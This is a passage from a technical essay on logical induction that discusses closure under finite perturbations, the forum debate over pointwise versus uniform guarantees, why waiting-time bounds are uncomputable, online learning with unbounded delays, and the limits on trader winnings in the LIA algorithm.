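A logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues call this *closure under finite perturbations*. In their example, someone ruins the reasoner's beliefs on the 23rd day by setting every price to 0.

The reason is that exploitation requires unlimited winnings. Suppose a trader could exploit the changed prices, and the last change was on day N. It made only finitely many trades through day N, so its total gain or loss on them is at most some fixed amount. A second trader could do nothing through day N and then copy the first, storing the changed prices in case the first trader's strategy depends on them. The two traders' worths would never differ by more than that fixed amount, so the second trader would also have unlimited possible winnings and bounded possible losses. But it would trade only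 at the original prices, so it would exploit the original logical inductor, which is impossible.

This makes it possible to splice the default rule onto LIA. Choose any day N, and let a reasoner run LIA in the background from day 1 while it announces the following prices:

- up to day N, the default rule's prices, with c = 1/2
- after day N, LIA's prices

The announced prices differ from LIA's on at most N days. Since LIA is a logical inductor, the announced prices also form a logical inductor. This holds whether N is a million or 10^100.

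Suppose someone else uses the default rule and stops on day N. Their prices up to that day are identical to those of the spliced logical inductor, so the criterion alone can't show that they did worse than a logical inductor by then. The same argument works for any other computable prices, including ones that put 99% on "1+1=3" every day until N. If a statement about the prices up to day N is true of every logical inductor, it is true of every computable way of setting prices on those days.

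Using the default rule forever still fails the criterion, because the trader that sells the four combinations of two unsettled sentences then makes a dollar every day.

The spliced prices also satisfy provability induction. For a sequence with slow proofs, the N in that theorem is then later than the day of the splice. So no upper limit on N holds for all logical inductors, even for one particular sequence and margin.

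### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A blogger who goes by Rob made a similar criticism of the 2016 paper in a Tumblr post and defended it in the forum thread *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, where he posted as IAFF User 240. He mainly objects that the criterion depends only on whether a trader can make unlimited money, not on how quickly the reasoner corrects the error that the trader exploits. As a result, the guarantees are *pointwise*, meaning that the reasoner eventually learns each pattern, but there need not be a common day by which it has learned many of them. A *uniform* guarantee would give one day by which the reasoner has learned every pattern in some class to a stated accuracy.

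Suppose a reasoner learns pattern 1 on day 10, pattern 2 on day 100, and in general pattern k on day 10^k. This satisfies a pointwise guarantee, which requires only that the reasoner eventually learn each pattern. But by day one million it has learned only six of the infinitely many patterns, and it will take another nine million days to learn the seventh.

Rob compares this to two ways of finding a root of an equation. Newton's method uses the slope of a function to improve each guess. Starting from 1, it finds the square root of 2 to eleven decimal places in four steps. Another method is to list all the fractions in an arbitrary order, test them one at a time, and keep the best so far. This also converges, because the list contains fractions as close to the root as you like, but it could begin with a billion fractions larger than 1,000. Rob objects that the second method meets the technical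 definition of convergence without doing what people want from a root-finding method, and he sees the same problem in the way LIA works through a list of traders.

According to one reply in the thread, a single trader can enforce many patterns at once. It can check a growing number of sentences for coherence, look for several kinds of statistical pattern, and search for proofs in different ways, as long as its total running time stays polynomial. If no such trader can exploit the market, the reasoner must eventually do well on all of those patterns together.

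Suppose one efficient program can write down the nth sentence of the kth pattern, for every n and k, and all of these sentences are theorems. We can arrange them in rows, with row n containing the nth sentence from each of the first n patterns. Reading the rows in order gives a single efficiently listed sequence. For any margin, provability induction then gives a single day N such that every sentence after place N in the list has a price within that margin of 1 by the day matching its place. Pattern 1,000 first appears at the end of row 1,000, which is place 500,500. So if N is earlier than that, the reasoner has learned the pattern by about day 500,500, instead of day 10^1000.

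The reply shows that Rob's description is too pessimistic about collections of patterns that one program can list. The reply doesn't extend to all patterns, because no single efficient program can list every efficient sequence of theorems. Given any such list, we can build a sequence that isn't on it by choosing, for each k, a simple theorem that differs from the kth sentence of the kth pattern. The reply also doesn't give a date for N. If someone uses the default rule for the first 10^100 days, the combined list can have an N later than that.

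The same reply argued that a fully uniform guarantee, such as a day after which no trader can increase its wealth by more than, say, 1%, would be too much to ask for. A trader can have hard facts stored in its program. If it happens to store the correct block of six distant digits of π, it can buy that block at the right price, a millionth of a dollar, and multiply its stake by a million. Its profit would not be evidence of bad reasoning, because the price was right. The reply suggested limiting each trader's total winnings, as LIA already does, instead of limiting when it can win.

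Rob accepted that uniform results are hard to get in this framework, but he saw this as a failure of the framework. The paper introduced efficient traders and this definition of exploitation. He thought researchers should look for a different way to set up the problem if these lead to guarantees that are too weak and the obvious stronger guarantees are out of reach.

### The criterion and the algorithm

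Another participant in the thread, who had developed a related theory of forecasting, defended the paper on different grounds. They argued that proving even a weak asymptotic property can be difficult and useful, and that much of theoretical computer science consists of asymptotic results. They added that a particular construction may have stronger properties than its definition requires, as Bayesian inference has properties beyond those established by the best-known theorems about its long-run convergence.

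The splice proves that some algorithms satisfying the logical induction criterion have worthless prices on day one million, but it doesn't prove that LIA is one of them. LIA's prices on that day come from a specific calculation, which someone could study directly.

Rob agreed that the construction might lead to good practical algorithms, but he doubted that the criterion would help explain their success. He asked what would happen if LIA stopped adding traders after some enormous number M. LIA adds its kth trader on day k, so if M is 10^100, the modified algorithm's prices would match LIA's for the first 10^100 days, and nobody would ever see a difference. Yet the proof that LIA is a logical inductor would not work for the modified algorithm, because it depends on eventually including every efficient trader.

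The forecasting researcher answered that the shortened algorithm would still resist the first M traders. For a particular sequence of theorems and a particular margin, provability induction needs only one trader, so if that trader is among the first M, the prices still end up within the margin. Rob replied that the paper proves infinitely many properties, but the shortened algorithm keeps only finitely many, and the paper doesn't indicate which ones.

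The splice meets the criterion but can have terrible prices for the first 10^100 days. There is no proof that the shortened algorithm meets the criterion, but its prices are exactly LIA's over the same period. Someone who stops within that time needs to know which traders the algorithm simulates early on.

This depends on the order of the list. Rob compares LIA to structural risk minimization, a statistical method for choosing between families of models, such as polynomials of different degrees. In the long run, the order in which the method considers the families doesn't matter, but with limited data it works well because it starts with the simpler ones. LIA's list of traders can be in any computable order, including one that starts with a billion useless strategies. The forecasting researcher suggested putting traders with short programs first, reasoning that simple patterns are more likely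 to matter. Both thought a good order might help, but neither had a theorem showing how much.

### The limiting prices

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, a forum post by Diffractor, proves that a reasoner that announced the same prices every day would be open to exploitation, even if those prices were the limiting prices P_∞, which are fully coherent.

The proof uses an infinite string of bits about which the axioms prove nothing. For each m, there are 2^m sentences giving the possible values of the first m bits, and exactly one of them is true. A trader goes through all of these sentences in order. Each day, it sells whatever it holds and spends one dollar on the next sentence. Since prices never change, it gets its dollar back at each sale, so it can never lose more than a dollar.

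Its possible winnings have no limit, though. At level 10, the prices of the 1,024 sentences add up to a dollar, so at least one costs no more than 1/1,024 of a dollar. On the day the trader buys that sentence, it gets at least 1,024 shares and would be at least 1,023 dollars ahead if the sentence were true. At level 20, the possible gain is more than a million dollars. The gains can even keep growing within a single world, which we can find by choosing the cheaper value for the first bit and then the cheaper continuation at every level.

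(A commenter pointed out that the post's own example for arithmetic doesn't quite work, because some of its sentences imply others and so not every string of bits is possible. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead, which fixes the problem.)

The trader can't do this to a real logical inductor, because the price may fall before the trader sells, and then it doesn't get its whole dollar back. Diffractor concludes that the criterion restricts how prices move on the way to the limit, and suggests that the criterion may be too strong. The splice, which uses the default rule for a million days and then switches to LIA, satisfies the criterion, but a reasoner that uses LIA for a million days and then somehow jumps to P_∞ fails it, even though it is right about every theorem from then on. At least one forum participant has given this result as a reason for abandoning logical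 induction.

Diffractor's post suggests two ways to relax the definition of exploitation. One is to ignore winnings that occur only in a set of worlds with probability zero. The other is to require that the trader's wealth tends to infinity in some world. In the example, the trader's wealth spikes only occasionally, and on most days the trader is a dollar behind in the world where it does best.

The commenter doubted that the second change would be enough and sketched another trader. This one looks for a sequence of sentences where a share in the first costs at most 1/2 of a dollar, a share in the first two joined by "and" costs at most 1/4, a share in the first three costs at most 1/8, and so on. It spends the maximum amount at each step and keeps the shares. It gets at least one share each time but never spends more than a dollar in total, so its wealth grows without limit in a world where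 all of the sentences are true.

Abram Demski has described a weaker criterion that does allow constant prices. Roughly, a trader exploits the market under this criterion only if it makes the money, so accumulating shares that pay off only in less and less probable worlds doesn't count. Demski says a pricing rule that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, and he credits Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. This result doesn't cover P_∞, which suits only one deductive process, whose theorems are built into it from the start. Demski hasn't published the definition or the proof, and he warns that his short description of the theorem isn't quite adequate.

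If the theorem is right, Diffractor's result is less worrying, since a reasoner that has to learn from whatever theorems arrive can't start with P_∞. But the weaker criterion wouldn't help a reasoner that stops on day N, because it is easier to meet than the original and so also allows the default rule on the first N days.

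## Can a reasoner calculate how long it must wait?

The price of every sentence eventually settles near its limit, although the splice shows that this can take extremely long for some logical inductors. But a reasoner runs one particular algorithm, so it only needs to know how long that one takes. It could find out with a *waiting-time bound*, a program that takes a sentence φ and a tolerance ε, always halts, and outputs a day f(φ, ε) after which P_n(φ) stays within ε of P_∞(φ). The reasoner could then compute f(φ, 0.01), run until that day, and know that the price was within 0.01 of its limit.

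No logical inductor has a waiting-time bound. A participant addressed as Alex gave a short argument for this in the forum thread about Rob's criticism.

Suppose f exists. For any sentence φ, we can compute f(φ, 1/4), run the inductor until the day after day f(φ, 1/4), and look at the price of φ. Let A be the set of sentences whose price is above 50 cents on that day.

- If the axioms prove φ, the limit is 1, so the price is at least 75 cents and φ is in A.
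- If the axioms refute φ, the limit is 0, so the price is at most 25 cents and φ is not in A.
- If the axioms do neither, φ may end up in A or outside it.

A program could therefore decide whether any given sentence belongs to A, and A would contain every provable sentence and no refutable one, but no such set exists.

### A program that does the opposite

Two sets are *recursively inseparable* if no program that always halts can answer yes for every member of one and no for every member of the other. The program may answer either way about anything in neither set. The provable and refutable sentences of Peano arithmetic are recursively inseparable.

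Suppose a program S did separate them. Programs can contain a copy of their own code, so we can write a program Q that runs S on the sentence "Q outputs 0", then outputs 1 if S answers yes and 0 if S answers no. Since S always halts, so does Q, and a proof in Peano arithmetic can trace Q's run step by step and establish what it outputs. If S answers yes, "Q outputs 0" is refutable and S should have answered no. If S answers no, the sentence is provable and S should have answered yes. S is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

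The same trick applies directly to a waiting-time bound. Let Q compute f("Q outputs 0", 1/4), run the inductor until the following day, and output 1 if the price of "Q outputs 0" is above 50 cents and 0 otherwise. On that day, the price is at least 50 cents away from its limit. The reasoner could get the right answer by running Q, but that includes running the inductor for the whole supposed waiting time. The axioms settle "Q outputs 0", so the difficulty doesn't come from undecidable sentences.

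Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result in which f only has to work for theorems. If the axioms prove φ, the price of φ must be above 1 − ε on every day after f(φ, ε), and f may output any number for other sentences. They show that we could use such an f to decide whether any given φ is provable, by running two searches at the same time:

- One looks for a proof of φ.
- The other looks for a margin ε and a day n later than f(φ, ε) on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

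If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, the other search succeeds, because the limiting price of an unprovable sentence is strictly below 1. Running both searches would therefore always decide whether φ is provable in Peano arithmetic, which no program can do.

The fact about unprovable sentences is half of a theorem called *non-dogmatism*. The other half is that if the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting price is above 0. If the limit were 0, a trader could buy shares at ever lower prices, spending only a dollar in total, and accumulate an unlimited number of shares in a sentence that might be true.

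Alex's argument requires f to work for refutable sentences too, but it assumes less about the prices. It covers any computable method whose probabilities approach 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences. This includes the default rule, under which the wait for a sentence lasts until it is proved or refuted. So a reasoner that switches from logical induction to the default rule still can't calculate how long it must wait.

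### Which bounds are still possible

The result means that no single program can calculate the waiting time for every sentence. Each sentence still has a waiting time, and some program prints that number, although we may not know which program.

For each length L, there are finitely many sentences with L characters, so one of them has the longest waiting time at a margin of 25 cents. If a computable function of L were at least as large as this time for every L, it would give us a computable waiting-time bound, which cannot exist. So for any computable function, including L², 2^L or a tower of L twos, there are infinitely many lengths at which some sentence takes longer.

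We can bound the wait for classes of sentences that a program can decide. For "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7", we can estimate how many steps the calculation needs, and so find a day by which the deductive process will have the answer. The default rule is right from that day on. LIA's price might still be wrong when the proof arrives, but we can modify LIA so that on day n every sentence in D_n costs exactly a dollar and its negation costs nothing, and let it choose the other prices as before. The result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can gain or lose on the fixed prices in any world consistent with D_n. However, the reasoner still has to wait for the proof, and by then it no longer needs a probability.

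A more useful bound would give a day before the proof arrives, but Q limits this too. Consider all claims about the outputs of programs that halt within T steps, for some large T. Suppose the bound gave a waiting time so short that a program could calculate it and run the inductor for that long, all within T steps. Then Q would also halt within T steps, and it would make the bound fail. So for the whole class, waiting until the price is reliable can't take much less computation than running the slowest programs. A narrower class that excludes programs like Q, such as claims about the digits of π, could still have a better bound.

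A limit on the total error is also still possible, because it doesn't have to say when the errors happen.

### The other theorems about what happens eventually

Alex acknowledged that logical induction offers subtler reasons to take a price seriously before it is near its limit. For instance, provability induction is useful long before the proofs arrive. But Alex argued that these patterns hold only eventually, just as prices converge only eventually, so the theorems aren't strong evidence that the patterns will appear in a reasonable time.

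The day N in provability induction is also impossible to calculate in general. Suppose a program takes any efficient list of sentences and any margin, always outputs a day, and is right whenever the sentences on the list are all theorems. We could give it a list that repeats a single sentence φ forever. If φ is a theorem, the output is a day after which φ's price stays within the given margin of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that this kind of bound is uncomputable, so the program can't exist. The same argument rules out a general calculator for the theorem about statistical patterns, because the sentences on a list that repeats one theorem are true 100% of the time.

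So Alex is right that these results have the same problem, at least if we want a method that covers every sequence. But this argument relies on lists that repeat sentences whose provability we don't know, so it doesn't show that N is large for the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, or for the digits of π. For these, we have neither a useful upper limit on N for LIA nor a proof that N must be large.

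Alex compared logical induction to problems in complexity theory. An algorithm that takes n^12 steps gives some hope that a practical one will follow, but an exponential-time algorithm gives much less hope if the problem provably has no polynomial-time one. Alex thought logical induction was roughly in the second position, with computability in place of efficiency. Alex then suggested a closer comparison, to randomized algorithms that are right only very slightly more than half the time. Each run is quick and a majority vote over enough runs would be reliable, but the number of runs needed can be hopelessly large. Similarly, an efficient approximation to logical induction might complete each day quickly but never complete enough days.

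Both comparisons are about the worst case. The sentence "Q outputs 0" is designed to defeat a particular bound, and a reasoner may never need to know about sentences like it. We would need separate results to find out how long the reasoner must wait for ordinary questions.

### Facts stored in a trader

Even if we could calculate every waiting time, there would be no day after which all traders stop making large gains. The trader with six digits of π stored in its program is one example. The participant who made this argument in the thread added that self-reference provides other opportunities for large gains but didn't give a construction, so we give one below.

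Let R_n be a program that calculates the day-n prices of the thousand sentences "R_n outputs 1" to "R_n outputs 1,000", and then outputs the number in the cheapest sentence. Exactly one of them is true, so for large n, a logical inductor's day-n prices for them add up to about a dollar. The cheapest sentence costs at most about a tenth of a cent, and it is true because R_n outputs its number. A trader with R_n's output written into its program can buy shares in that sentence on day n and multiply its money by about 1,000. With a million sentences, the factor would be about a million.

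This works on every sufficiently late day. So for any factor and any day, some trader can still multiply its money by that factor after that day. This limit differs from Alex's because there is no waiting time to calculate, whereas the waiting time for a single sentence exists but may be impossible to calculate.

These traders don't exploit the market, because a finite program can store only finitely many answers. To keep winning forever, a trader would have to efficiently compute R_n's output for infinitely many n. The logical induction criterion implies that no efficient trader can do that.

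### When the answers arrive late

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will learn the answer within a day, and that delay will be the same ten years from now. In mathematics, D_n already contains the quick answers, so the sentences that need a probability on day n are the ones that take longer to settle, and some are never settled. No computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether a sentence was provable by checking every proof up to that limit.

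*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies what a learner can achieve when the delay before it sees an outcome can grow without limit. In *online learning*, a learner predicts a sequence of outcomes one at a time, and most of the theory assumes that it sees each outcome immediately or after a limited delay. The paper's motivating example is a learner that watches many small computations finish and has to predict the results of computations too large to run. The outcomes in the model are random, which avoids the problem of defining the right probability for a fixed mathematical fact.

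The learner can consult a set of *forecasters*, programs that make their own predictions. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster in the set. A learner is *consistent* if its expected regret per prediction approaches zero, which is a common goal in online learning. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor show that consistency is impossible in general when delays are unbounded.

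Their example uses a series of fair coins. The learner predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times, and so on. It makes all its predictions about a coin before seeing how that coin landed. The loss is the square of the difference between the predicted probability of heads and the result (1 for heads, 0 for tails). The best possible prediction is always 50%, which gives a loss of 0.25 each time. A "gambler" that always predicts heads with certainty has a loss of 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails. If the first five coins land as shown, the total losses are as follows.

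| Coin | Predictions | Result | Total loss of the 50% forecaster | Total loss of the gambler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Tails | 2.75 | 11 |
| 3 | 100 | Tails | 27.75 | 111 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Heads | 277.75 | 111 |
| 5 | 10,000 | Tails | 2,777.75 | 10,111 |

After the fourth coin, the gambler has made up for all its earlier losses and is ahead by about 167, or 15% of the largest loss possible so far. This can happen again at every later coin, so the average regret of the best possible forecaster doesn't go to zero. No other learner can solve the problem if the set includes a gambler that always predicts tails as well as the one that always predicts heads. Whenever a learner's average prediction gives 50% or less to the side a coin lands on, the learner falls far behind the gambler that always predicts that side. To avoid this, it would have to give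 more than 50% to the correct side of every coin.

Giving less weight to later predictions, so that each coin counts about equally, fixes this example. But the same difficulty returns if the kth coin repeats 10^(10^k) times instead. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a similar problem could arise in real computations, for example if one chaotic component appears in many parts of a large physics simulation.

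The calibration theorem for logical inductors is weak for a similar reason, since a single unpredictable digit of π can determine most of the sentences so far. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, noted in 2016 seminar slides that avoiding exploitation seemed to require calibration only on sequences of bets that are settled quickly enough. Sequences whose answers arrive within a known time may therefore allow better guarantees than those whose delays keep growing.

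The paper on delays also gives an algorithm, EvOp, that learns despite the gamblers. It compares two forecasters only on predictions where they clearly disagree, and after counting one prediction it waits for the answer before counting another. It therefore scores a gambler at most once per coin, however often the coin repeats. The gambler's average loss on these scored predictions is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the 50% forecaster, so the gambler falls further and further behind. EvOp copies the forecaster with the best worst-case score against the others, with a small handicap for forecasters later in the list.

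Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if some forecaster makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, and all the answers it predicts eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to that forecaster's. They don't prove that EvOp learns to match the best available forecaster when none is optimal.

EvOp can take an extremely long time to converge. Suppose the answer to a prediction made on day n arrives on day 2^n. A learner that starts on day 1 gets its first answer on day 2, and if it predicts again as soon as each answer arrives, the next three come on days 4, 16 and 65,536. The fifth comes on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Five answers are hardly enough to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a bound for a finite set of forecasters, but the bound involves repeating the delay function in this way, and they say that calling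 it weak "is an understatement". If the outcomes come from running arbitrary programs, some of which never halt, the delays have no finite limit and the bound doesn't apply.

### Do other learners have the same problem?

Vanessa Kosoy, the forecasting researcher who defended the paper in the thread, replied that learning speed cannot and should not be uniform. If two models of the world make the same predictions until some very late time, no learner can tell them apart before then. For example, one program might output 0 on every input, while another outputs 0 on inputs below 10^100 and 1 on all others. Kosoy pointed out that people also take longer to notice complex patterns than simple ones.

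She gave Bayesian inference as a comparison because its speed depends on the probability the learner initially gave to the right hypothesis. Suppose each observation is twice as likely under the right hypothesis as under its only rival. The right hypothesis then takes about 20 observations to reach even odds if it starts at one to a million, and about 40 if it starts at one to a trillion. Since a learner can consider hypotheses with smaller and smaller initial probabilities, no fixed number of observations is enough for all of them.

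This is a good answer to the complaint that logical inductors learn different patterns at different speeds, but it doesn't fully answer Alex. The Bayesian learner in this example can calculate that it needs 20 or 40 observations, and if it gets one a day, it knows how many days to wait. But a reasoner that learns from proofs might know how many answers it needs without being able to calculate when they will arrive. Kosoy told Alex that she was more interested in using these ideas for forecasting than for formal logic. In forecasting, observations often arrive on a schedule.

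She also agreed that researchers should study convergence rates, but thought it unreasonable to expect everything from one paper. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between the time an inductor spends computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to converge. They leave the size of the tradeoff as an open problem. LIA has no definite running time until someone chooses the order in which it lists traders and searches through possible prices.

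A reasoner that can't calculate its waiting time can still estimate it. For example, "The price of φ on day 1,000,000 will be above 90 cents" is a claim about a computation that finishes, so a logical inductor can price it on day 1,000. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if an efficient method generates programs that never halt, a logical inductor learns to expect them to keep running for a very long time. If the programs search for proofs that don't exist, the reasoner learns not to expect an answer soon, even when it can't prove that none will come. But these estimates, like its other prices, are only guaranteed to become accurate eventually.

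## What does the known algorithm guarantee on every day, and what does it cost?

No program can calculate how long every price will take to settle, but LIA does limit how much money each trader can make, and that limit holds on every day, starting with day 1. The limit comes from the way LIA calculates its prices, so it need not hold for other logical inductors.

### How LIA sets a day's prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build LIA from three subroutines. MarketMaker finds prices at which a given trader earns almost nothing, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines the traders on LIA's list into one large trader. Each day, TradingFirm computes the combined trades as a function of the prices, and MarketMaker then sets the prices.

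Suppose first that there is only one trader, which buys 1 − 10p shares of "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" when the price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling. It buys half a share at 5 cents, sells a share at 20 cents, and does nothing at 10 cents, so MarketMaker should set the price at 10 cents. If the trader instead bought a share no matter the price, MarketMaker would have to charge a dollar, because a share never pays more than that.

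With several sentences, the trader's demand for one share can depend on the prices of the others, and it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses a rule for adjusting prices. If V(φ) is the price of φ, and T(φ) is the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at the current prices, then

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The rule adds the trader's shares to the prices, which raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, and it keeps every price between 0 and 1. The trades vary continuously with the prices, so the new prices do too. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then implies that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so it can't profit, whichever sentences are true.

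Applying the rule repeatedly doesn't always lead to such prices. In the example with π, a price of 0 becomes 1, a price of 1 becomes 0, and the rule never reaches 10 cents. So MarketMaker goes through the possible lists of rational prices until it finds one that is good enough. On day n, a list is good enough if the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars under any assignment of true and false to the sentences it trades. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and so on, so the trader's total gain always stays below a dollar.

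Budgeter limits a trader's possible losses to a budget of b dollars. Suppose the budget is 1 dollar, and the trader first tries to buy ten shares at 40 cents each. It could lose 4 dollars, so Budgeter cuts the purchase to a quarter, or 2.5 shares. Because the full purchase could have lost more than the budget, Budgeter also cancels all the trader's trades from the next day on, even if the shares later pay out. A copy of the trader with a budget of 5 dollars makes the full purchase and keeps trading. Budgeter never changes the trades of a trader whose possible losses stay below b dollars.

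Nobody knows in advance how much money a good trader will need, so TradingFirm includes a copy of every trader for each budget of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It multiplies the trades of the kth trader with budget b by 2^−(k+b), and these weights add up to 1. The kth trader starts on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but on a given day all the copies with large enough budgets make the same trades, so TradingFirm can add up their weighted trades in one step.

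The list of traders has to include every efficient one, but no program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list every pair of a program and a polynomial, and stop each program at the time limit its polynomial sets. A program that hasn't produced a valid trade by then doesn't trade that day.

A firm with two traders that bet on one distant digit of π after another shows how prices improve. At price p, the first trader buys 0.1 − p shares of "this digit is a 7" and the second buys 0.5 − p shares. Over all budgets, the first trader's copies have a total weight of 1/2 and the second's have 1/4. Their trades cancel out at (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/4) / (3/4), or about 23 cents. The second trader buys shares at this price that pay 10 cents on average, so it tends to lose money. As it does, Budgeter removes its copy with a budget of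 1 dollar, then the copy with 2 dollars, and so on, which halves its weight with every dollar lost. If the first trader keeps all its copies, the price moves as follows.

| Second trader's losses | Its remaining weight | Price of "this digit is a 7" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/4 | 23.3 cents |
| 1 dollar | 1/8 | 18.0 cents |
| 2 dollars | 1/16 | 14.4 cents |
| 3 dollars | 1/32 | 12.4 cents |
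| 5 dollars | 1/128 | 10.6 cents |

Theorems affect LIA's prices only through Budgeter. MarketMaker accounts for every assignment of true and false, even ones that contradict the meaning of "and", while Budgeter counts a trader's losses only in worlds consistent with D_n. When deduction proves φ, traders that sold φ have lost money in every remaining world and buyers have not, so the price rises because the sellers run out of money. A newly proved theorem therefore gets a high price only if some trader on the list buys it.

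### A limit on each trader's winnings

Garrabrant and colleagues use these subroutines to prove that no efficient trader exploits LIA. They don't say how much a trader can win, but we can derive a figure from the lemmas in Section 5 of their paper.

MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below 1 dollar. Budgeter keeps the losses of each copy within its budget, so the kth trader with budget b can cost the firm at most b × 2^−(k+b) dollars. Adding this up over all traders and budgets gives exactly 2 dollars. Now let B be the total gain of one particular copy, on any day and in any world consistent with the theorems so far. The other copies can't lose more than 2 dollars between them, so

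2^−(k+b) × B − 2 ≤ the firm's total gain < 1,

and therefore

B < 3 × 2^(k+b).

So a trader's winnings must come from the other traders' budgets or from the dollar that MarketMaker can lose through its approximations. Together, the traders can keep a price wrong only as long as their budgets cover the losses.

We can apply this to the default of 1/2 for every unsettled sentence, which allows a guaranteed profit on the four true/false combinations of two unsettled sentences. If the four prices add up to s dollars, a trader sells s − 1 shares of each combination, or buys 1 − s shares of each if s is less than 1. Exactly one combination is true, so the trader gains (s − 1)² dollars in every world. Under the default, s is 2 and the trader gains a dollar a day.

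A budget of 1 dollar is enough for this trader, since it takes no risk. If it is third on the list, its winnings stay below 3 × 2⁴ = 48 dollars. After the trader starts, LIA's prices for the new sentences the trader trades each day therefore match the default on fewer than 48 days. The same trader would win about a million dollars against the spliced logical inductor that uses the default for a million days. So the limit on winnings rules out some prices that the logical induction criterion allows.

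However, if the trader is number 100 on the list, the limit is 3 × 2^101, or about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars. If the trader gains a dollar a day, LIA could keep its default prices for 240 trillion years, even if it completed a billion days every second. Smaller errors can also last longer than large ones. If the four prices add up to 1.10 dollars instead of 2, the trader gains only a cent a day, and even if it is third on the list, it can take up to 4,800 days to reach its limit.

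The trader can do much better by making larger trades. Suppose it multiplies its trades on day n by 2^n, which is allowed because an efficient program can write 2^n in binary. If it starts on day 100 and the prices still follow the default, it gains 2^100 dollars that day, 2^101 the next and 2^102 the day after. The total is 7 × 2^100 dollars, which exceeds its limit of 6 × 2^100, so LIA's prices can't match the default on all three days. The same is true for any starting day k, because the total would be 7 × 2^k and the limit is 6 × 2^k.

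For this kind of error, each place further down the list therefore adds about one day of delay, because the trader can't start before day k. Someone who knows the order of the list can find k by searching it for the right program. This gives them a computable upper bound on how long LIA will keep using the default for these sentences. The bound doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because "exactly one of the four combinations is true" follows from the meanings of "and" and "not", so a reasoner doesn't have to wait for a proof of anything.

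### Bets that can lose

If prices come from giving every truth assignment equal weight, no trader can make a guaranteed profit on a single day. So to show that LIA does better, we need traders that buy shares without knowing what the shares will pay out. These traders can't double their trades every day, because Budgeter would scale the trades down, but they can reinvest their winnings.

A trader can bet on the slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. It starts with 1 dollar and looks for a sentence of the form "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" priced at 50 cents or less. It puts all its money into that sentence, waits for the run to finish, and looks for another. Each successful bet at least doubles its money, so after m of them it has at least 2^m dollars. It could lose its first dollar if an output turned out to be anything else, so we give it a budget of 2 dollars. Its limit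 is then 12 × 2^k, where k is its number on the list, which allows at most k + 3 successful bets. Even trader number 100 can therefore find such a sentence at 50 cents or less at most 103 times when it is ready to buy.

The Benford sentences need a more careful trader, because only about 30.1% of them are true. It also starts with 1 dollar and bets on one sentence at a time. If the price of "the first digit is a 1" is p, it buys or sells enough shares to multiply its money by 0.301/p if the sentence is true and by 0.699/(1 − p) if it is false. This is called Kelly betting. The trader needs a cap on its trades when p is near 0 or 1, but this doesn't matter at the prices here. At the equal-weights price of 11.1 cents, it spends about 21% of its money on shares. Its money is multiplied by 2.71 if the first digit is a 1 and by 0.79 otherwise.

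These factors have a useful connection with the log score. The logarithm of the trader's money is exactly LIA's total penalty on the sentences it has bet on, minus the penalty of a forecaster who always says 30.1%. The trader can never lose its whole dollar, so a budget of 1 dollar is enough, and its money stays below 1 + 3 × 2^(k+1) dollars. Therefore

LIA's penalty − the 30.1% forecaster's penalty < ln(1 + 3 × 2^(k+1)).

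The right-hand side is 3.9 nats if the trader is third on the list and 71.1 nats if it is 100th. This holds for any sequence of answers, whether or not they look random.

A forecaster who uses equal weights loses about 0.13 nats per sentence to the one who says 30.1%. After about 30 answers, the total loss is more than LIA can lose to that same forecaster if the trader is in third place. If the trader is at number 100, this takes about 540 answers. From then on, LIA has a better total score on these sentences than equal weights. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this bound sets a definite point by which LIA must beat a default, though the point is a number of answers, not a date.

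How long this takes depends entirely on how quickly answers arrive. For the first digits of powers of 3, a computer can produce 540 answers almost immediately. For the much larger numbers in the Benford test, even the third answer will probably never arrive, so we can't infer anything about LIA's prices there from the limit.

Learning theorists call this kind of guarantee a *mistake bound*, because it limits the total error but not when the errors happen. For example, suppose one of a million rules always gives the right answer, and a learner follows the majority of the rules that haven't yet been wrong. Every mistake eliminates at least half of those rules, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, but the last could come after a trillion correct answers.

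A participant in *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* suggested limiting each trader's total winnings, with a mistake bound in mind. A trader's initial wealth would set its limit, and simpler traders could start with more. In the derivation above, a trader's initial wealth is its budget multiplied by its weight, and it can never gain more than 3 dollars on that scale. A trader that starts with a thousandth of a dollar can gain at most 3,000 times its initial wealth.

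### Choosing the traders' weights

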